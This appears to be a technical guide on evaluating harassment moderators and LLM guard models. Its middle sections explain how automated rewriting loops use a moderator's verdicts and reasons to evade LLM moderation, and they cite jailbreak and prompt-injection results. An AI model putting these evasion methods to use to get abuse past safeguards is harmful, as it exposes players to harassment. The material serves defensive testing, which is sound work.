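In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. All five missed too much implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. They also flagged too many replies opposing hate, reclaimed slurs, and harmless messages about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI and Amazon did slightly better than the others.

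The two kinds of error probably have a common cause. The researchers found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate. A service that does this will flag a harmless sentence containing the word and pass a hateful one without it. Changing the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

Functional tests are good at exposing such shortcuts. Each group of short test sentences checks one ability, such as understanding negation or recognising that someone is objecting to hate. HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, introduced these tests to hate speech detection. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it showed that Perspective had fewer problems than freely available models but still struggled with negation, replies opposing hate and reclaimed slurs. HateCheck didn't cover implicit hate or dialects.

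A builder can adapt the method to harassment:

| Ability | Should flag | Should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding negation | "dana is a flumper" | "dana is not a flumper" |
| Recognising an objection | "everyone call dana a flumper" | "everyone stop calling dana a flumper" |
| Finding the target | "dana is trash, get rid of her" | "this sword is trash, get rid of it" |
| Judging advice | "dana, quit the game, nobody likes you" | "dana, quit the game and restart it" |

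In the first two rows, a moderator that reacts only to "flumper" will get the left column right and the right column wrong. An overall score would hide this pattern, but separate scores for each row make the cause easy to see. Replacing Dana's name with other people's names and with group names also shows whether the verdict depends on the target.

These sentences are too simple to show how well a moderator works in real chat, even if it passes them all. Each failure reveals a specific problem that a builder can try to fix.

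### A new rulebook

A message can break one platform's rules but not another's. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobloxGuard-Eval, a test based on Roblox's unusually detailed rules. It contains 2,872 requests to a chatbot, each paired with the chatbot's answer. Policy experts labelled 892 of the answers as violations. The categories include familiar ones, such as hate speech, but also political figures and attempts to send users to other platforms.

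| Model | F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval |
|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 |
| ShieldGemma 7B | 0.56 |
| BingoGuard 8B | 0.26 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.24 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.15 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.04 |

Four of the six rival models had an F1 below 0.30. Flagging every answer would have given an F1 of 0.47, so these four must have missed most of the violations. They did much better on other tests. WildGuard, for example, scored 0.84 on BeaverTails. A guard model that has learned one list of harms may not flag a chatbot for discussing a politician if the list doesn't cover it.

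The winner had a large advantage because the company that built it also wrote the test. To make training data, Nandwana and colleagues gave an LLM a policy document containing all the safety categories and had it invent requests that might lead to violations. About 174,000 of the model's 384,000 training examples were made this way. When they trained a version without these examples, its F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval fell from 0.80 to 0.20.

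The results are better evidence that a company can teach a model its own rules with synthetic examples than that the model adapts without tuning for the task. The paper presents the high score as evidence of such adaptation, but the version trained only on public data is a fairer test, and it did worse than BingoGuard.

A more direct test would give one model the same messages under two servers' rulebooks, one that allows friendly insults and one that bans them. The builder would collect 100 messages whose correct verdict differs between the two, such as "gg you flumper" between friends. A model that ignored the rules would give each message the same verdict both times, so it would be right exactly half the time. Accuracy well above 50% would show that the model was using the rulebook.

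In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested their guard model on WildGuardTest, a set of chatbot requests they hadn't used in training, first with the model's usual list of harms and then with WildGuardTest's own list. F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.82. The model and messages were the same in both tests, so the gain came from changing the list. Writing out a new platform's rules is therefore worth trying before retraining the model.

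### Does reasoning help with unfamiliar messages?

RSafe is built to reason step by step about the rules before it gives a verdict. Zheng and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 public examples, rewarding it for using the required format and reaching the right answer. They argue that a model that reasons about rules will handle new harms better than one that has only learned from examples.

Zheng and colleagues' results on unseen data don't isolate the effect of reasoning. With its usual list of harms, RSafe had the same F1 on WildGuardTest as Llama Guard, 0.77. It did better on requests worded to get around safeguards (0.67 against 0.61) and worse on ordinary ones (0.85 against 0.87). The two models also differ in training. A version of RSafe without reasoning performed worse, but they report its scores only on the six benchmarks whose training data they had used.

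In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) ran a more controlled comparison by training the same small Llama model on the same 127,465 examples, once with written reasoning and once with only the labels. Both versions averaged an F1 score of about 0.814 across 13 public test sets. LeanGuard, an encoder with about a third as many parameters, reached 0.829 with roughly a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard.

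The written reasoning rarely affected the verdict. When Na had a reasoning guard generate its reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. The encoder also did better when false alarms had to be rare, finding 45% of the harmful texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 10% for the reasoning guard.

Na's average doesn't separate familiar sources from unfamiliar ones, so it can't resolve the disagreement about generalisation either. Na suggests that the usual benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve results, and expects reasoning to help more with rules that take several steps to apply.

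Nandwana and colleagues trained Roblox Guard with and without written reasoning and tested both versions on four datasets that they describe as outside its training data. Reasoning raised F1 by 3.9 points on HarmBench and 0.6 on ToxicChat, but lowered it by 1.1 on SafeRLHF and 1.2 on XSTest. It also lowered the score on RobloxGuard-Eval from 82.3% to 79.6%.

Reasoning therefore has no reliable advantage on unfamiliar data in these experiments. A small encoder is a sensible place to start when the rules are fixed and there are plenty of labelled examples, but it needs retraining whenever the rules change. Most of the models compared date from 2025 or earlier, so builders should run the same test on current ones.

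### How much of this is about harassment?

Very little of this evidence concerns people who harass other people.

| Source | What the test contained | Harassment of individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly machine-written hate speech about groups | Not tested separately |
| Pinneri and Louizos | Chatbot answers to prompts about groups | Not tested |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Social media posts, mostly hate against groups | No separate results |
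| Hartmann and colleagues | Hate speech against groups | Not tested |
| Nandwana and colleagues | Chatbot answers | 34 examples of threats, bullying and harassment |
| Zheng and colleagues | Requests to chatbots and their answers | No separate results |
| Na | Requests to chatbots and their answers | No separate results |

A builder can learn little even from the 34 examples in RobloxGuard-Eval. They make up less than 4% of its violations, so a model could miss them all and still get an excellent overall score. If a model found 20 of the 34, its true recall on similar examples could plausibly be between 42% and 74%.

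The Instagram study comes closest to testing a classifier on personal harassment from a new source. In it, toxic-bert, an encoder trained mostly on short public texts, detected 13 of 40 harassing private messages. That result is consistent with poor performance on a new source, but the study had no comparable score on familiar text.

A platform will therefore have to build its own test. It could start with 200 reported messages that reviewers have confirmed as harassment and 200 harmless messages from similar conversations. Writers could then make reworded and indirect versions of these messages, and reviewers could label every message again under a second rulebook. A further 400 messages from a server the developers have never used would test the classifier on a new source. The platform would need to measure recall and the false positive rate separately for each version. With 200 harmful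 messages, a measured recall of 60% would be accurate to within about seven percentage points.

Developers should study the messages that the moderator missed, but those messages are no longer unfamiliar once developers have used them to improve the prompt or the training data. The platform can let developers see half of the set and keep the other half for the final check. It will also need to add new messages regularly, because players will keep inventing them.

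## Testing against writers who adapt to the moderator

When hash marks replace "dana is a flumper", Bo can change the wording and send it again. A test that uses a fixed set of messages doesn't capture this, because it records only what happens to each message once.

Repetition alone makes a big difference. Suppose each of Bo's rewordings has a chance p of getting past the moderator, whatever happened to the others. His chance of at least one success in K tries is

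1 − (1 − p)^K

If the moderator catches 90% of a writer's rewordings, p is 0.1, and ten tries give him a 65% chance of getting at least one through. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to show that a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% after 90 tries.

The formula doesn't account for what Bo learns from earlier attempts. If the moderator blocks every version that contains "flumper" and passes one that doesn't, Bo knows to avoid that word next time, so p rises. But p can also fall if he runs out of wordings that Dana would understand.

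Research on protecting LLMs from attack shows that a static test can greatly overstate how well a defence resists a determined attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an LLM reads on somebody's behalf. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They used a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. A player in a game chat has far less, so the 90% figure doesn't carry over.

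Static tests can also rank moderators in the wrong order. In *Yuvion LLM*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Alibaba's moderation model Yuvion-8B with GPT-5.4. On a fixed set of abusive messages, Yuvion-8B had a macro-F1 of 93.8% and GPT-5.4 had 90.8%. The researchers then had a program rewrite abusive messages to get past each model, and multiplied the share that got past by a score for how well the rewrites kept the original meaning. Lower is better on this measure. Yuvion-8B scored 21.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 10.7%, so the model that did better on the fixed test was easier to evade.

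### How EvoHarmBench works

The same Alibaba team published a more detailed adaptive test, *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), in August 2026. They started with 5,002 Chinese messages from shopping, social media and local-service platforms, all of which had escaped moderation until users reported them. An LLM selected messages whose writers seemed to be evading moderation, and experts recorded what each one meant and how its writer had disguised it. The messages fall almost equally into five categories: abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and adverts that draw people to outside contacts.

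Software then sorted messages with similar meanings and disguises into 229 clusters of 5 to 25. The test looks for one set of rewriting instructions that works on a whole cluster, because people who find a successful disguise tend to reuse it. For each cluster, it repeats these stages over twelve rounds:

1. A rewriting model changes every message, following the current instructions.
2. The moderator passes or blocks each new version and gives a short reason.
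3. A comparison model reads the original and the new version together, and rates from 1 to 5 how well the harmful meaning has survived.
4. A reflection model reads the verdicts, reasons and ratings, decides what went wrong and proposes new instructions.
5. The program keeps the new instructions only if they score better than the old ones on the same messages.

In the main experiment, the open model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did all the rewriting, comparing and reflecting, so only the moderator changed between runs. The researchers chose it partly because it refused these tasks less often than the leading models did.

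### Why getting past the moderator isn't enough

A rewrite counts as a success only if the moderator passes it and the comparison model gives its meaning at least 3 out of 5. The paper converts the rating, s, to a scale from 0 to 1:

c = (s − 1) / 4

The threshold is therefore c ≥ 0.5. Here is how the measure would treat four invented rewrites of "dana is a flumper":

| Rewrite | Moderator | Meaning (s) | c | Success? |
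|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dana is a flummper" | Blocks | 5 | 1.00 | No |
| "dana is a florist" | Passes | 1 | 0.00 | No |
| "dana is such a 7" | Passes | 3 | 0.50 | Yes |
| "guess who flumps all day? dana" | Passes | 4 | 0.75 | Yes |

The moderator passed three of the four, but it was right to pass the sentence about a florist, so the true attack success rate is 50%. A test that ignored meaning would put the rate at 75%.

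The second condition matters even more in an adaptive test, because the program keeps whatever raises its score. If the score only measured how many messages passed the moderator, the program could reach 100% by turning every insult into a remark about Dana's job. To choose between instructions, the program averages c over the cluster, counting every blocked message as 0. In this example, the score is (0 + 0 + 0.50 + 0.75) / 4, or 0.31.

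### What happened to seven leading models

Jian and colleagues first gave each moderator the 5,002 messages as their writers had posted them, then ran the twelve rounds.

| Moderator | Original messages missed | Successful rewrites after twelve rounds | Successful rewrites, abuse only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
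| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

On average, the models missed 38.4% of the originals and 80.3% of the rewrites. The success rate rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off.

Some of the 42-point increase would probably have happened without feedback, because the program makes its first rewrite of the message before it receives any verdict. Feedback did help, since the success rate rose further in later rounds.

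The models did best on abuse, but they still missed 62.5% of the rewritten messages in that category. Abuse here includes swearing and discriminatory remarks as well as personal attacks, so this isn't a miss rate for harassment alone. The paper reports miss rates for the original messages only for all five categories combined, so we can't tell how much rewriting increased the misses on abuse.

No newer results on this benchmark appear to have been published, although all seven models now have successors. Related work from the following month gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* reran an earlier test of hate speech detectors and found that all the moderation systems were still ineffective against attackers who altered text to get past them.

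#### Rewrites that also fool other models

A writer can find rewrites that pass a platform's moderator without having access to it. Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites made against each of GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, and tested them unchanged on the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% still succeeded.

These models had also missed about a third of the original messages, so some of the rewrites might have passed anyway. Rewriting against a different model raised the miss rate by 14 to 21 percentage points from that baseline, while rewriting against the model itself raised it by 36 to 41. Somewhat less than half of the increase therefore carried over between models.

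A second moderator would have stopped some of these messages. For example, 76.6% of the sampled rewrites made against GPT-5.5 succeeded against it, but only 50.3% succeeded against Claude, so Claude must have caught at least a third of the rewrites that fooled GPT-5.5. That figure applies to a writer who adapts only to GPT-5.5. If a platform used both models, the writer would see their combined decision and could adapt to it.

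### Why fine-tuning barely helped

A builder might respond by training the moderator on real examples. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) three small open models on 5,000 messages from a working moderation platform, which experts had labelled half harmful and half harmless. The table gives the share of rewrites that succeeded after twelve rounds.

| Model | All messages, before | All messages, after | Abuse, before | Abuse, after |
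|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% | 96.8% | 97.0% |

Only Qwen3-4B improved overall, mostly because successful rewrites of pornographic messages fell from 98.6% to 79.0%.

The researchers think this happened because the models learned to reject familiar wordings, while the rewriting program kept moving to unfamiliar ones. The labels may also have been too simple. Each was only "yes" or "no", so the models got no information about what a disguised message meant. Training on experts' explanations of disguised messages might work better, but the researchers didn't test this.

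The test could also have hidden an improvement. More than 90% of the rewrites already succeeded before fine-tuning. If a trained model had resisted rewrites for eight rounds instead of two and then failed, its final score would have looked just as bad. On a real platform, the six extra rounds might matter a lot, because many users would have given up or lost their accounts by then. The paper also doesn't report how the small models did on the original messages, so the training may have helped with fixed messages and failed only against new rewrites.

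Training on more varied attacks may work better. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that a model trained on too few attack strategies was still easy to break. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacking model and several defending models trained against each other. The defenders improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against attackers that didn't learn. Both papers concern attacks on LLMs rather than abusive messages between people.

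Alibaba's Yuvion models are closer to the task. Their training included disguised messages and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions. *Yuvion LLM* reports a combined score for whether messages get past the moderator and keep their meaning, where lower is better. The 8B model scored 28.1%, compared with 34.4% for the Qwen model it started from, and the 32B model scored 20.6%, compared with 27.7% for its own starting model. For abuse alone, the 32B model improved only from 17.5% to 16.7%. The training also included a lot of material on policies and risks, so the disguised examples may not explain all of the improvement. These scores use a different measure from the twelve-round test, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared.

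### How far to trust the 80%

The twelve-round test shows that an automated writer can find weaknesses that a fixed test set misses, but it is much less useful for estimating how often real users get abuse past a platform's moderation.

**The benchmark has no harmless messages**, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure false positives. GPT-5.5 may have scored higher than GLM 5.1 on abuse because it detects disguised insults better, or because it blocks more messages of every kind.

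**For all five categories, the moderators had instructions to pass a message when the evidence was insufficient.** The researchers point out that the same instructions applied to the original messages, so leniency can't explain the whole increase. It could still explain part of it, because rewriting turns clear violations into doubtful ones, which the moderators are instructed to pass. A second run with stricter instructions would show how much this matters, provided it also measured false positives.

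**The test gave the moderator less information than a real platform could use, and gave the writer more than a real user would get.** Each moderator judged one message at a time, without the conversation or the sender's earlier attempts. A real platform could have detected that Bo had just failed to send something similar. The program that improved the instructions received the moderator's reasons, whereas a Roblox player sees only hash marks. For a cluster of 25 messages, the program could use about 300 verdicts over the twelve rounds. A single player would probably be suspended long before receiving that many, though a group with many accounts might not be.

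The messages had already gotten past the platforms' own moderation systems, so the 38.4% miss rate is a poor estimate of how often these models miss ordinary abuse. It also doesn't show that the models are worse than the platforms' systems, since they caught about 62% of the messages those systems had let through.

**The program developed its instructions on the same messages used to score them.** A set of instructions could therefore work on 25 particular messages but fail on others of the same kind. Showing that a disguise is reusable would require testing the final instructions on messages that weren't used to develop them.

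#### The result depends on who does the rewriting

Jian and colleagues also repeated the test on Gemini 3.1 Pro with two other models in place of DeepSeek.

| Model doing the rewriting | Success, all messages | Success, abuse only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% | 1.2% |

Gemini was the moderator in all three tests. The result with GPT-5.5 is so low mainly because it answered 79% of the requests with a refusal, a harmless message or a warning. Gemini had missed 37.1% of the original messages, so a user would have evaded it far more often by sending those than by asking GPT-5.5 to rewrite them.

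A builder who tested with GPT-5.5 might conclude from the 1.2% result that the moderator was almost impossible to evade. Test results should therefore include how often the rewriting model refused. The test should also keep the original message as an option, since a sensible user wouldn't replace a message that already evades the moderator with one that gets caught.

Each model both produced the rewrites and compared meanings, so some of the differences in the table may come from how strictly the models rated rather than how well they rewrote.

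#### The meaning score is weak

People checked a sample of 438 rewrites that had passed the moderators. They found harmful meaning in 228 of the 272 that the comparison model had accepted (84%) and in 128 of the 166 that it had rejected (77%). The model's rating was therefore a poor predictor of whether people would recognise the harm, and a difference this small could be due to chance.

Jian and colleagues call their success rate a conservative lower bound because the model rejected many rewrites that people still found harmful. But the model also accepted some harmless rewrites, which raises the rate. If the same proportions apply to the seven leading models, only 84% of the 80.3% counted as successes were real, or about 67% of all rewrites. Some of the remaining 19.7% were probably successes too, but even if the moderators had passed all of them and people had found 77% harmful, the total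 would be only a little over 82%. The corrected rate could therefore be anywhere from about 67% to 82%, and most of that range is below the published 80.3%.

Another difficulty is that the comparison model read the original beside each rewrite, which makes a disguise much easier to understand. Dana receives only the rewrite, so a message can score 3 out of 5 because its connection to the original is visible once you know what to look for, and still mean nothing to her.

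### Running an adaptive test on a platform

A platform can avoid most of these problems in its own tests because it has the conversations, the account histories and people who know its users. The steps below are a suggested design, and the numbers are starting points.

#### Get permission and keep the test away from users

Someone with authority over the system should give written approval for the test that states who may take part, what they may send and when they must stop. The testers should use a copy of the full moderation system, or a private channel like those in the Twitch audit. If an outside company supplies the model, its terms must allow this kind of testing.

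The people writing and reading the messages need to know that they will see abuse, and they should be free to stop. Only the people fixing the system should have access to the list of messages that pass, because others could use it to evade the moderator.

#### Start with messages the moderator blocks

The testers could begin with 100 insults from confirmed reports, all of which the current system blocks, and measure how many get through after repeated rewriting. Messages that already pass belong in an ordinary measure of recall, because including them in this test would make rewriting look more effective than it is.

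The test should give the moderator each message with the surrounding conversation and anything else it would have in normal use, including the sender's earlier messages and failed attempts to evade it. Otherwise the test will measure a weaker system than the one the platform uses.

#### Set a query budget

The query budget is the number of messages a writer may send to the moderator. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that a robustness figure without a stated budget reflects the test's assumptions about the attacker rather than the strength of the defence. The paper studies attempts to train a copy of a model from its answers, but the same point applies to moderators. One person can also get a larger budget by using several accounts.

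A platform can use its logs to decide how many tries each writer gets. If most users stop, or lose access to chat, within ten blocked messages, ten tries is a reasonable limit for a test that represents one user. A second test with 100 tries could represent a group with several accounts. Writers should see only what users see, which may be hash marks or a warning but never the moderator's reasons or scores.

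The report should give the success rate at several points within the budget. Let n be the number of starting insults, and let s(i, t) be 1 if attempt t at insult i passes and people confirm that it is still abusive, and 0 otherwise. Then the attack success rate within K tries is

A(K) = (1/n) × Σᵢ max( s(i, 1), …, s(i, K) )

One success is enough for Dana, so an insult counts once, however many of its versions get through. The twelve-round test instead scores the rewrites from one shared set of instructions, so a message that passed in round four but not with the final instructions would count as a failure.

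#### Use people as well as models

Human writers know what the community finds funny or insulting, and they can disguise messages in ways a model wouldn't think of. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario where the fixed attacks had all failed.

Models can produce more attempts than people can, at lower cost. The platform should try at least two models, since the choice made so much difference with Gemini, and report each one's results separately. Every writer, human or model, should have the same budget. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of tries and the way one of two jailbreak methods searched, a lead of 32 percentage points for one method became a lead of 50 for the other.

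#### Let people decide what still counts as abuse

Two readers who know the community should see each rewrite that got past the moderator in its conversation, without the original or the moderator's verdict. They should write down what they think it means before deciding whether it insults Dana. Mixing in harmless messages keeps them from assuming that every message is a disguised insult. If neither reader can find the insult, the rewrite has failed, at least for an audience of ordinary players. Testing codes that a small group shares would require readers who know them.

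An automatic judge becomes less reliable as the number of tries grows, because each rewrite that has lost its original meaning is one more that the judge could wrongly count as a success.

Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme disagreement between two automatic checks on jailbreaks that translated requests into less common languages. A simple check for refusal phrases counted 96.0% as successful, while an LLM that assessed the content of the answers counted only 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. A model can still help sort the rewrites, but people should confirm every success in the final figure.

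#### Add a matched harmless set

For every insult, the test needs a harmless message of similar length from a similar conversation. The writers who reworded the insults should reword these messages in the same ways, with unusual spellings, private jokes and exaggerated praise. Two readers should then check that the new versions are still harmless.

Harmless messages also matter in adaptive training. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the defending model received harmless requests and earned rewards for answering them, because otherwise it could have won by refusing everything.

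#### Repeat the test after each update

A new model, prompt, glossary or word list can change which disguises work. The platform should first resend the rewrites that succeeded in earlier tests, to see whether the update blocks them. It should then let the writers start again against the new version, because even if the update blocks every saved rewrite, Bo may need only two more tries to find one that gets through.

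Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) also note in *ContiGuard* that a detector updated to catch a new kind of disguise may forget earlier ones. They keep examples of the old disguises and train the new detector to represent them much as the old one did. A platform can keep similar examples for testing, even if it can't retrain the model.

Here are invented results for an update, using 100 insults and 200 harmless messages:

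| Measure | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Insults that get through within 1 try | 20% | 8% |
| Insults that get through within 3 tries | 34% | 21% |
| Insults that get through within 10 tries | 48% | 43% |
| Reworded harmless messages flagged | 4% | 11% |

This update would look like a success in a test that gave each writer only one try. With ten tries, the improvement is only five points, and with 100 insults, each of the two rates behind it could easily be off by ten points. The moderator also flags nearly three times as many harmless messages as before. The update slows Bo down, which may be useful if he gives up easily. Before releasing it, the platform should check which harmless messages the moderator now flags and how many tries people like Bo usually make.

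## Setting thresholds, second reviews and appeals

Harassment is rare in ordinary chat, so a moderator that seldom flags harmless messages can still be wrong about most of the messages it flags. Because a flag is such weak evidence, a platform has to decide what to do with flagged messages and how people can get mistakes corrected.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose players send 1,000,000 messages, and 5,000 of them are harassment. The moderator has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 1.5%, about the same rates as the two-stage LLM had on teenagers' Instagram messages.

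| Messages | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 14,925 | 980,075 | 995,000 |
| All | 17,925 | 982,075 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 3,000 / 17,925, or about 17%. In general, if π is the share of messages that are harassment, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Catching all 5,000 harassing messages would raise the moderator's precision only to 25%. To make half the flags correct at its current recall, the builder would have to cut the false positive rate from 1.5% to 0.3%.

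The same moderator's precision looks far higher on reported messages. If half of those are harassment, the formula gives 98%. The real figure would be lower, because a harmless message that annoyed someone enough to report it is harder to judge than an ordinary one like "anyone got a spare key?"

### What a second stage changes

Suppose a second stage rechecks every flag and drops 30% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. About 10,448 wrong flags and 2,700 right ones remain. Precision rises from 17% to 21%, and recall falls from 60% to 54%. The second stage clears about 15 harmless messages for each harassing one it clears by mistake. That may well be worth it, but about four in five of the remaining flags are still wrong.

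The first stage produces 0.20 right flags for every wrong one. The second stage keeps 90% of the right flags and 70% of the wrong ones, which raises that ratio to 0.26 (0.20 × 0.90 / 0.70). To leave as many right flags as wrong ones while still keeping 90% of the right flags, the second stage would have to drop 82% of the wrong ones.

Repeating a weak check is a poor substitute. It would take seven such stages for half the flags to be correct, and by then recall would have fallen to 29%. Even this assumes that the stages make independent errors, but seven calls to one model would mostly repeat the same ones.

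### A threshold for each action

Hartmann and colleagues list temporary holds, warning labels, age barriers and leaving a post out of recommendations as alternatives to deleting a message. In a game, the platform could ask Bo whether he really wants to send the line, or hide it from Dana until she chooses to read it. Milder actions do less damage when the flag is wrong, so they can have lower thresholds.

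Let p be the probability that a message is harassment, M the harm of leaving a harassing message alone, and W the harm of acting on a harmless one. Acting does more good than harm when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, so the threshold is

p = W / (W + M)

| Action | Harm if the flag is wrong, compared with a miss | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the sender to reconsider | One-tenth | 0.09 |
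| Hide the line until the recipient clicks | Half | 0.33 |
| Remove the line | 4 times | 0.80 |
| Suspend the sender | 20 times | 0.95 |

The ratios are invented, and each platform has to choose its own. A builder who leaves the threshold at 0.5 is also choosing a ratio, because that setting is right only if a wrong removal and a missed insult are equally bad. The formula assumes the action prevents all the harm. Bo can click past a question, so the threshold for asking one should be somewhat higher than 0.09.

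The moderator's score usually isn't p. Suppose engineers used a test set that was half harassment to adjust the scores, so that 90% of the messages scoring 0.9 were harassment. In a chat where only 0.5% of messages are harassment, a score of 0.9 means a probability of about 4%, which is too low even to justify the question to Bo. The engineers need to check the scores against a labelled sample of the platform's own traffic.

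They also need to check the threshold in each language. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran an open toxicity classifier on harmless test sentences in 11 languages. Its typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag most of the Portuguese sentences but pass most of the French ones. Error rates also vary with the kind of text. When Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective, it wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in one English dataset and 42.3% in another.

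### Whose harmless messages the moderator flags

To catch more coded words and mock praise, a builder can lower the threshold or instruct the moderator to be more suspicious. Either change adds wrong flags, and some people get many more of them than others. The moderator might flag Dana for writing "bo called me a flumper again, can someone help?", which repeats the insult to report it, or flag a friend who tells Bo to stop. It might also flag players who use slurs that their own community has reclaimed, or who write in a dialect that the model handles badly. Harmless sarcasm can be wrongly flagged too, as GPT-4.1's results on Turkish showed.

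Sabadin and colleagues measured the problem with test sentences that resemble hate but are harmless, such as objections to hate and friendly swearing. They compared these with hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swearing. The English results for three guard models were:

| Guard model | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% | 15% |
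| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% | 9% |

The large Qwen3Guard beat the small one on both measures, so a better model can reduce both kinds of error. PolyGuard missed almost no hateful sentences, but it flagged most of the harmless ones. It was only slightly better than the large Qwen3Guard at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones (ROC AUC of 0.87 against 0.84), so most of the difference between them comes from their thresholds for flagging a sentence.

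The small model also flags many more harmless sentences when the threshold for a flag is lower. It can label a text "unsafe" or "controversial". When Sabadin and colleagues counted only "unsafe" as a flag, it flagged 40% to 50% of the harmless sentences in ten of the languages. When they counted "controversial" as well, it flagged 78% to 85%. Even when they counted only "unsafe", it flagged about 65% of the sentences that quoted or mentioned hate to oppose it, and 52% of the sentences with reclaimed slurs.

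These rates are much higher than a platform would see in ordinary chat, because the researchers chose sentences that are easy to mistake for hate. The developers of all three guard models designed them to check requests to chatbots. Sabadin and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the behaviour-based detection they recommend, because all three work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that sells that kind of detection. They didn't test Tuteliq's products.

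An average can hide this sort of error. If 10,000 of the million messages quote or answer abuse, and the moderator wrongly flags 64% of them, they account for 6,400 of the 14,925 wrong flags, yet the overall false positive rate is still 1.5%. A builder would notice the problem only by measuring the rate for such messages separately.

People who reply to abuse have another disadvantage: they usually address the abuser directly, and the word "you" can lead a moderator to flag a harmless sentence. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5 classified "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

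*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on reclaimed slurs. It tested four moderation models and four general LLMs on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The models' agreement with the majority of the annotators ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. Agreement was worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, for which the best model reached a kappa of only 0.04.

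The test was hard for the models in one respect, because the annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which a moderator can't learn from the post. On a real platform, a moderator might be able to use the writer's profile or earlier messages.

Rewriting the policy helped some models. When Chance and Chang rewrote ShieldGemma's policy so that reclaimed language broke no rule, its F1 for identifying reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its average violation score fell by 0.06 for derogatory posts as well as by 0.13 for reclaimed ones, so the new wording would also let some real abuse through. Adding definitions worsened the judgements of Llama 3 and another general model.

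Recent measurements on dialect are scarcer. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best emotion detectors it tested wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in that dialect, and joy less often. A moderator that treats anger as a sign of abuse could easily make the same mistake, though those detectors weren't being used for moderation.

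A low number of flags doesn't mean that a language community is well served, either. In Hindi written in Latin letters, all three guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences than in any other language, but they also missed the largest share of implicit hate, 40% to 77%.

### Where to send the doubtful cases

| Option | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A slower model for doubtful messages | Computing and delay | Evasive messages that the first model confidently passes |
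| Closer review of senders whom the filter has often blocked | Some players get more scrutiny than others | Senders whose messages the filter never blocks |
| Human review | Staff time, and exposure to abuse | Slang that the reviewers don't know |
| A milder action than removal | Some abuse stays visible | Wrong flags, which still affect the same people |

A slower model is the natural first choice for second reviews, because it can read more context and check a glossary. It should also review a random sample of the messages the first model passed.

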